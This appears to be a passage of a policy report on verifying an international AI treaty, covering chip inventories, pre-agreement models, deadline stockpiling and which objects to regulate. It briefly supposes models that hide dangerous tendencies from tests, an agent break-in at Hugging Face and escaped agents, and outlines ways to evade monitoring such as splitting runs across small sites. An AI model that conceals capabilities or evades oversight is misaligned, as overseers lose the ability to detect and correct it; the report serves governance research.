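Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. Ten thousand hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours at full speed. This argument is strong if a treaty's limit is as low as 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP, the same chips would need more than three years to reach the limit, so inspectors could tolerate many more missing chips.

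### How many chips there are

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were in operation, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, by the same article's guess, so an inventory that covered only the best-known AI developers would miss most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that five large American companies owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

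| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 9 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies (legal purchases and Chinese-made chips) | About 1.2 million | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 5 million | About 24% |

"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and firms that run their own models. Their chips will probably be the hardest to inventory, because each owner has relatively few.

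Chinese companies' holdings grew nearly fivefold in two years, according to New York Times figures in the newsletter post *Weekly*, but their share of the world total fell. The gap between the United States and China is a little smaller when measured by location. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The table's 5 percent for China leaves out smuggled chips, which could account for most of the difference between the two Chinese figures.

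All these figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers infer who owns the chips mainly from company revenue, analysts' reports and capital spending. Most of the 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The count leaves out gaming cards, which can also train models. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on China's AI computing as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country discloses little.

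The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. If growth continued at that rate, companies would sell another 33 million during 2026, bringing the total sold to roughly 50 million by the end of the year.

Suppose an agreement that covered only new chips took effect in January 2027. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the old chips' share of it after t years would be:

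share = 1 ÷ 2.5^t

On this calculation, the old chips would make up 40 percent of the total after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. But all 50 million would still be outside the agreement, except those that had broken or been retired. Their share would also fall much more slowly if the agreement limited production. If sales were frozen at their late-2026 level of about 11 million chips a quarter, the old chips would still make up more than 25 percent of the total after three years.

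Waiting for the old chips to wear out would take a long time too. AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI, though the exact figure is disputed. Because sales have grown so quickly, more than four-fifths of the 50 million would be less than two years old when the agreement began. If every chip lasted five years, over 40 million would still work at the start of 2030, and the last would fail at the end of 2031. Owners would also have a reason to keep the old chips running longer, since those would be the only unmonitored chips.

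### The first inventory

The MIRI draft covers existing chips as well as new ones. Article V gives each state 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, register it and move it into a declared facility. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would check the reports against several years of sales records.

Those records would have to come from several companies. Chip designers such as NVIDIA often sell to a server manufacturer, which may sell to a distributor, so the designer's accounts may not name the final owner. The draft also calls for records from server companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Most chips are so new that three years of complete records would cover more than nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity.

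Suppose the records show that buyers in one country received 60,000 H100s, but owners there declare only 55,000. Officials find that companies resold 3,000 of the missing chips abroad and that 1,000 are in groups too small to need registration. The owners of the last 1,000 say the chips broke and they threw them away. Nobody issued destruction certificates before the agreement, so officials can't check this claim.

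Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners, or subsidize electricity for owners who move their chips to a monitored site. They also suggest paying a reduced price for broken chips, mainly to prevent secret repairs. This would also give owners a reason to keep broken chips, which officials could then count.

Foreign inspectors would see less than the national authorities. They might check only samples of the sales data. They would also visit places that use unusual amounts of electricity, such as aluminum smelters, to check that none had become a secret data center. Scher and colleagues think sales records would help even against a secret government project, because it probably bought its chips from ordinary suppliers at some point.

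The 120-day deadline is probably unrealistic for the smallest clusters, and the draft contradicts itself about them. Its Appendix D sets out a staged schedule that starts with the largest sites and allows two years for the smallest:

| Deadline | Clusters that must be registered | Time the smallest of these would need to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
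| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 4 months |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in its group would need for a banned training run, so larger clusters in the group could finish one before they have to be registered. A cluster of 900 H100s, for example, would not have to be registered until day 100 but could finish a banned run in 13 days. The draft asks states to begin tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s before the agreement starts, so authorities should already know about many of the larger clusters, but this tracking would also miss a cluster of 900.

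Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more time to hide chips. To reduce this risk, under Appendix D, officials would go to the largest data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing hardware. A treaty could also set an earlier deadline for declaring chips than for moving them, because moving chips may require new buildings, but within a few weeks owners can report where their chips are.

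Governments could use public data to agree on a list of the largest data centers during negotiations, and concentrate their search on the rest. Epoch AI's public database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*.

### What happens if the inventory is incomplete

Later inspections depend on the first inventory, because inspectors compare the chips they find with the register. If a government leaves out 20,000 chips at the start, all the later checks may still find no discrepancy. New chips will match the factory's records, and the declared sites will hold the number of chips on the register. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness, since plutonium left out of the opening inventory never appears as a loss.

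Syria shows that an incomplete declaration can do damage for years. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Other countries helped to remove and destroy them, and international inspectors oversaw the destruction. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, which Syria amended many times. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the convention's inspectors held the Syrian government responsible.

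An incomplete inventory also makes honest mistakes look like cheating. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its count of Oracle's chips, according to its *Changelog*. The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent. If a government made a mistake of that size in a treaty declaration, its rivals would probably not believe it was an accident.

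Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Either might then hide some as insurance, which would make the other's suspicion correct. A treaty could let states add forgotten chips to the register without penalty during the first two years, as long as inspectors had not already found them.

### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. The number must be much higher now. MIRI puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 at about 30, and Epoch AI has projected about the same number above 10^26 by the start of 2027. If training compute has grown tenfold across the whole range of models, 50 to 100 models should now be above 10^25 FLOP, and well over a hundred above 10^24. These estimates are rough because developers keep the size of many of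 their largest training runs secret.

Many existing models have open weights, so the MIRI draft tries to stop people from making them much stronger rather than from using them. It counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

The limit allows more training for models that use fewer weights to process each word fragment. By the usual formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 billion more word fragments, or 0.3 percent of its original training text. DeepSeek-V3, which uses far fewer weights per fragment, could train on another 450 billion, or 3 percent of its original amount. The limit would therefore prevent a developer from repeating a large part of a model's original training on new data, but it would allow almost all ordinary fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards.

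DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case, because its developers greatly improved an existing model without repeating its pre-training. They reported in *Nature* that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If the chips ran at a third of their full speed, this was about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft would probably have banned this as a single run, though it was not far above the limit. Part of the computation generated answers for the model to learn from, which a developer could argue was inference. If the computation needed for such an improvement falls threefold a year, a developer could have made the same improvement a year later with about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit.

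The hardware limits also support this rule less than they support the ban on new training. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10^23. The memory limit makes it difficult to retrain all the weights of a very large model on such a cluster, but someone could instead train a small adapter, which needs much less memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, so they would fit within the 1,280-gigabyte limit.

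The rule also treats similar models differently depending on their age. Suppose a university trains a small model with 10^21 FLOP in the month before the agreement begins. Afterward it could add no more than 10^23 FLOP to that model in a single run, but with approval it could train a new model with almost ten times as much. Meanwhile, a company with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP could, with approval, add another 9 × 10^22. A limit on a model's total training computation would treat the university more sensibly, but it would forbid any further training of the largest old models, even to fix a fault, so the treaty would need an exemption for repairs.

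A developer could also use a powerful model from before the agreement to train a new one, a method called distillation. The training could use up to 10^24 FLOP, and the post-training limit wouldn't apply. The technical body could prevent this by keeping distillation off its list of approved training techniques, at least for runs large enough to need approval.

A treaty could be stricter with old models whose weights are still private. Governments could require developers to register these models, keep them in declared facilities and never publish them. These rules would need to take effect early, because governments can't withdraw a model once its developer has published it. Ordering developers to delete the models would achieve little, since nobody can prove that no copy remains.

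### What earlier agreements did about existing stocks

Disagreement over existing stocks has helped prevent one nuclear treaty. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The mandate left open whether the ban would also cover material that countries already had. Pakistan wants existing stocks included, because a ban on new production alone would preserve India's advantage. India and most of the recognized nuclear powers prefer to limit only future production. Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009.

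An AI agreement that covered only new chips would put China in a position like Pakistan's. It would preserve an American lead of about seven to one in computing capacity, so China would have good reason to refuse. The MIRI draft only partly solves this problem, because it would place both countries' old chips under inspection but leave the United States with far more of them for permitted work. China might ask for a limit on each country's total. It would also have to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips. An amnesty would make the inventory more complete, but the United States would be forgiving violations of its own export controls.

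The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their existing weapons in stages. They had to destroy 1 percent of the most dangerous ones within three years of the convention's entry into force in 1997, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and the rest within ten. A country could ask for an extension of up to five years, to 2012. Russia didn't finish until 2017 and the United States until 2023, partly because destroying nerve agents safely was expensive and people living near the planned plants objected. The convention survived these delays because inspectors could see that the work was continuing. An AI agreement that required states to move or modify millions of chips should probably allow for delays too, and set interim targets so that other parties can tell whether a country is slow or cheating.

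The convention is more lenient about very old weapons. Farmers in Belgium and France still dig up gas shells from the First World War, and no government could declare them all. Countries may treat weapons made before 1925 as toxic waste, and they don't have to declare weapons they buried on their own territory before 1977 unless they dig them up. An AI agreement could similarly exempt old, slow chips that would cost more to find than they are worth. The exemption would have to depend on a chip's speed as well as its age, because chips from 2025 will stay dangerous much longer than a corroded shell.

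The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Its parties had to make the ships unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. They could convert a few into aircraft carriers, as the United States did with the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. A list of names avoids arguments about definitions, but it works only for things that are few and easy to see. An AI treaty could name large data centers, and perhaps the most capable private models, but not clusters of 17 chips.

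The EU AI Act gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into compliance if they put it on the European market before August 2, 2025. Newer models had to comply from the start. This delay works for rules about documents and risk assessments, which a developer can complete late. It would work much less well for a ban, since two years is long enough to use or copy a dangerous model.

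### The rush to finish before the deadline

If a treaty treats existing models and chips more generously than new ones, developers and governments have a reason to get as many as they can before it starts. Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep using a model trained with 10^27 FLOP if training finished the day before the agreement took effect. A day later, the draft would ban a training run a thousandth of that size, apart from special exemptions. Slow negotiations would therefore give companies time to build what the negotiators were trying to prevent. At current growth rates, the world's stock of chips would also grow 2.5-fold during a year of talks.

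Governments and companies have reacted to deadlines like this before. In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests at the end of October. The country then carried out 37 tests between September 12 and October 30. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory because they expected new American export controls, which came that December.

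The EU's deadline gives some evidence the other way. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days too late to get two extra years to comply, so it apparently did not value the extra time much. But the EU was asking for paperwork and safety measures, and a company would hurry much more to avoid a ban.

One way to prevent a rush is to give little warning. On the first day of the Washington conference in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the other delegations by proposing an immediate halt to battleship building and naming more than 60 ships to scrap. Even this was slightly too late, because Japan had commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* less than three weeks earlier and refused to give it up, although the Americans and the British argued that it was unfinished. The final deal let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States complete two more battleships and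 Britain build two new ones.

Surprise would be harder with AI, because companies would have to help draft the technical rules. Negotiators could instead choose a cut-off date in the past, such as the day the talks began, and count later models as new. Developers might then claim that a recent model was older than it was. To prevent this, negotiators could have developers submit hashes of all their private models on the first day of the talks. A hash reveals nothing useful about a model, but it would later prove that the file had existed on that date. The treaty would treat any private model without a registered hash as new, and ban its use if its training had exceeded the limit.

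The best protection against countries stockpiling chips before the deadline is to monitor old and new chips in the same way, as the MIRI draft does for larger clusters. Stockpiling would then not add to a country's unmonitored computing capacity. It could still help the country if the agreement later capped production, because the country would need fewer new chips. Negotiators could reduce this advantage by limiting each country's total based on what it owned before the talks were announced.

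None of these rules would help with weights that developers publish during the talks. A backdated ban could make it illegal to use such a model, but people around the world would already have copies. The United States and China would therefore need to agree at the start that their developers would not publish the weights of any new model above a set size until the talks ended.

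## Matching the regulated object to the risk

Negotiators have to agree on which danger they want to prevent before they can choose whether to regulate chips, data centers, training runs, weights, developers or deployment. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that although inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed below a limit on training computation, someone would still have to show that the limit reduces the risk.

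### Thresholds that follow their purpose

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advised lawmakers to decide what a rule should achieve and then choose a threshold to fit. A law meant to protect startups can exempt companies with few employees, for instance, while a law against misuse of a particular ability can test models for that ability. They describe four kinds of threshold:

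| Basis of the threshold | Example for AI | Example from another field | When a regulator can know the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | American firms with ten or fewer employees need not keep some injury records | Before development |
| Cost | Training computation | Factories need a permit if they could emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants | Before training, as an estimate |
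| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties | After deployment |

The timing matters because a duty can't begin before anyone knows whom it covers. A developer that learns after launch that it has enough users to be covered can't go back and take more care with its training data. Only thresholds based on the developer or the cost of training can apply before a model exists.

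Outsiders must also be able to check the figure. New York City requires employers to publish audits of some hiring software, but in practice employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from only 18. Under a treaty, the outsider would be a rival government, which would have even less reason to trust a self-reported figure.

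For rules on safety, Bommasani and colleagues favor tests of dangerous abilities and measures of impact, though they concede both are hard to use. They would use training computation only to choose which developers to examine more closely. They also warn against using ordinary measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

### Loss of control over a more capable model

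A developer could lose control of a model as soon as it exists, perhaps during internal testing, so a rule that applies only from release would come too late. The training run is the last step a treaty can regulate in time to prevent this.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, wants to stop large runs now. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Scholefield and colleagues would let large runs continue under audit and pause them only if the risk became unacceptable. Which approach is better depends on how much warning developers will get. If dangerous tendencies show up gradually in tests, audits could catch them with much less disruption than a ban. If they appear suddenly, or if models can hide them, only a limit set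 in advance would help. Nobody knows how much warning there will be. Both approaches also assume that nobody has trained a dangerous model yet.

### Automation of AI research

AI research could become too fast for people to supervise once a developer uses enough capable models as researchers. This could happen inside one company, without a release or an unusually large training run, so the developer is the most useful object to regulate for this risk. It could report how much of its research its models do and how many chips those models use, and data center inspectors could verify the chip count.

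Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before models can automate AI research. Some developers see this automation as part of the solution because automated researchers might work out how to make AI safe. Automating safety research was the goal of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team and is a focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be untrustworthy or too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger systems would be more dangerous to build. The developers' view supports requiring reports and supervision instead of a ban.

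A ban on research would be hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using whistleblowers, sting operations and automated code reviews. Scher and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But this becomes less reassuring as models take over the work, because an inspector could interview every researcher at a company and still not learn what its agents had done.

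### Misuse by outsiders

Outsiders can misuse a model if they get access to it through a published copy, a stolen copy or a company's service. A treaty could therefore require companies to secure model weights, test models before publishing them, and check the customers of their model services. A limit on training is a poor match for this risk because small models can be dangerous too.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about what those tests should prove. Luca Righetti argues that a model that answers biology questions correctly may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade policymakers the danger is real, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe. Their rule would delay many harmless models, but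 under Righetti's standard a dangerous one could be released while researchers organized a trial. Developers should probably bear the burden of proof before they publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterward. A company that can still withdraw a service could reasonably face a lighter test.

A biological attacker also has to make the pathogen, so controls on laboratories and on companies that sell synthetic DNA would help, whichever model the attacker used. A hacker needs no such materials, so controlling access to the model matters more for cyberattacks.

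### Accidents with agents

An agent can cause an accident once its developer connects it to outside systems or lets it act unsupervised for a long time. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this can happen before release. The best match for this risk is a rule on deployment that applies from internal use onward, combined with incident reports from developers.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. They would begin with a short, precise list of harms, because regulators in other fields have missed serious cases among too many trivial ones. That is sensible for a state agency with a small staff, but even a short list in a treaty should include break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

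### Military advantage

A country gains a military advantage when its forces use a model for planning, hacking or weapons. Outsiders can rarely see this use, so they cannot easily enforce a rule against it. They can count chips, so a treaty could instead limit each country's total computing capacity, much as the naval treaties limited warship tonnage. This would restrain the scale of military AI without revealing what it does, but it would also limit civilian uses.

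Scher thinks governments have less to gain from superintelligence than from nuclear weapons, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner too. This argument is persuasive only to a government that expects to lose control. It doesn't apply to weaker systems that find targets or break into networks, because those systems give their owners an advantage. Baker and colleagues note that a country that held back alone could therefore put itself at a disadvantage.

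A leading country that pauses may stay ahead a little longer than the initial gap suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But in the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower learns partly from the leader, so it has less to learn as the gap closes and catches up more slowly.

### One case under five treaties

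Suppose a firm takes an open model with 70 billion weights, which another company trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP before the agreement. The firm fine-tunes it on about 120 billion word fragments, which takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It splits the training among three sites, two in one country and one in another. Each site has 16 H100s, and at full speed the chips finish in 12 days.

The firm then runs 10,000 agents from the new model. If each agent writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second and the chips run at a tenth of their full speed, the agents need about 700 H100s, which the firm rents in one data center. The model's size, the size of the sites and the chips' speed are assumptions, and changing them would change some of the results.

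Here is how five simple treaties, each regulating one object, would treat the firm:

| What the treaty requires | What it sees | What it permits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners register every AI chip | About 750 chips, with their owners and locations | Any work on registered chips | The fine-tuning and the agents |
| Inspectors monitor each site with more than 16 H100s | The data center with the agents | Inference there | The fine-tuning, because each site is just small enough |
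| Developers get approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and none may exceed 10^24 | The fine-tuning, if the firm reports it | The fine-tuning, once approved | The agents |
| Developers register and test models before sharing their weights | The new model, if the firm shares it | Private use of the new model | The agents, because their users receive no weights |
| Companies that spend over $100 million a year on AI get a license | Nothing, if the firm is small | Everything the firm does | The fine-tuning and the agents |

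Small changes to the wording would alter these results. The treaty on training runs would ban the fine-tuning if it also counted the compute from the original training, which already exceeds 10^24 FLOP. The treaty on weights could cover the training if it treated each exchange of weights between the two countries as a transfer. At $2 per chip-hour, the agents would cost about $12 million a year and the fine-tuning about $56,000 with chips running at half their peak speed, so a spending threshold would have to be very low to cover the firm. If a large company did the same work, its license could cover both the training and the agents.

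The MIRI draft combines several of these rules. It counts the fine-tuning as post-training because the model is older than the agreement. The run uses more than 10^22 FLOP but less than the 10^23 FLOP at which the ban starts, so it needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The three sites work together, so they count as one covered cluster of 48 H100s, and each country would have to declare its part. If each site had 400 H100s, all three would be covered separately and the run would take about 12 hours.

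The inspectors would probably reject the plan anyway. The draft restricts research on training across scattered sites, so that method is unlikely to be on its list of approved techniques. The firm could apply again to do the same training in one declared data center.

The draft would then let the firm run its 10,000 agents. Inspectors would monitor the data center and confirm that the chips were doing inference, but the draft doesn't limit the number of agents. Its ban on certain AI research would apply to the agents, though a power meter would not reveal violations. If the firm spread the agents over 45 separate clusters of 16 H100s, the clusters would count as one only if the agents worked together. The draft is thus much stricter about 12 days of training than about what the agents do afterward, which could be more dangerous.

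### The objects compared

The table applies the four tests for a regulated object to the six main candidates.

| Object | Can others verify it? | How could someone evade it? | What does it leave uncovered? | Is there a precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Well for new chips, because few factories make them, but less well for old chips with incomplete records | By smuggling chips or designing them to fall just below the definition | What the chips compute | Partly, in nuclear material accounting, though a chip remains after use |
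| Data centers | Well for large sites that satellites can find, but poorly for small ones | By using many small sites or a secret military building | The purpose of permitted inference | Yes, because inspectors already visit nuclear and chemical plants |
| Training runs | Only indirectly, through chips and developers' records | By splitting a run or finding a more efficient method | What people do with finished models | Partly, in the limit on nuclear test explosions, whose size was hard to measure |
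| Weights | Poorly, because copying leaves the original in place | By hiding a copy or training a new model on the old one's answers | Misuse through a service, which needs no copy | Weak, because the United States withdrew its export control before companies had to comply |
| Developers | Fairly well for large companies, which have offices, accounts and many employees | By moving abroad or shifting work to a small firm | Small firms and military programs | Yes, in aviation, where an international body audits national regulators |
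| Deployment | Poorly, because the purpose appears only in private requests and answers | By running a model on private chips without filters or records | Models that developers have trained but not yet used | Partly, in shared rules for investigating air accidents, which apply after the harm |

No object does well on all four tests. Data centers probably do best on verification and precedent, but inspecting them reveals little about whether the permitted work is safe. Deployment is closest to most of the harm but is among the hardest to inspect.

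### Banning one thing and counting another

A treaty can avoid some of these weaknesses by placing its ban on one object and using another to check compliance. For example, a ban on large training runs can rely on a count of chips, because a developer with few chips would need too long to finish one. The largest cluster that can safely remain unmonitored is:

chips = training limit ÷ (speed of one chip × acceptable waiting time)

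With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a wait of two years, this gives the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s. A limit of 10^26 raises the threshold to 1,600, and a limit of 10^27 raises it to 16,000, which is within the range that satellites can reliably detect. The lower the limit, therefore, the more intrusive the inspections have to be. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would have to find clusters that fit in a closet, while a treaty that stopped only the very largest runs could leave most universities and companies alone.

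The link between the two objects weakens as developers learn to train with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to stop working before the other methods do.

Most proposals already use hardware this way. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, but only four require approval before training and only two license developers or users. They also found that the proposals pay more attention to preventing violations at monitored sites than to finding hidden sites.

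Hardware checks can also support rules on licenses and safety tests. Baker and colleagues observe that many rules require much of the same work, because inspectors first have to identify the models, data and code a developer used. Governments could therefore start with an agreement to share test results and later add a limit without building a new inspection system.

This only works if the checks are reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that Belfield's plan and several others depend on tools that are not yet good enough for regulators, such as meters on chips and mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules.

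### What each added layer costs

A chip register is the least intrusive option, though it requires manufacturers to disclose their customers and governments to agree on what an AI chip is. With data center inspections, owners also have to worry about spying, and governments have to decide how to treat military sites. Checks on training require access to code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Checks on the purpose of inference may expose users' private conversations. Limits on research are more intrusive still. The MIRI draft, for example, would allow foreign interviews with scientists and monitoring of where they work.

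Each layer also gives negotiators more to argue about. The MIRI draft leaves the definition of a chip factory, the monitoring of training and the destruction of old chips to unwritten annexes. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. This made the treaty easier to sign, but an AI agreement could lose much of its value while governments negotiated its details.

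Gan's model helps show when an extra layer is worthwhile. Two countries can sustain an agreement if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperation. But if computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If both countries also do matching safety research that each can verify, it lasts until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

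These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast, but they suggest that governments should spend money on making inspections cheaper before adding more. A cap on chip production might also be worth the political difficulty, because it would slow the growth in computing capacity that makes cheating easier.

### Agreements that need no physical object

Governments can agree to warn each other about AI incidents without counting chips or admitting inspectors. The United States and China, for example, have agreed to set up an incident channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a simple but formal system for notifying the other side and sharing information, and describes it as relatively achievable.

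Nuclear power provides a good precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors. They could agree quickly because the convention didn't limit anyone's reactors.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend copying the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. The paper finds that such talks can last if the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both see some value in them. But the talks are still easy to interrupt. China canceled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives,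 visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

Another narrow agreement could keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Bessent has said the United States and China would discuss a protocol for this. Each government could secure its own developers' model weights and share warnings about thefts without letting the other inspect its laboratories.

Agreements like these suit dangers that both governments want to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues found that many people fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, and that reporting works best for risks that everyone involved wants to reduce. A government might quickly warn a rival about escaped agents that threaten both countries' banks, but it would have little reason to report an accident that revealed a secret military program.
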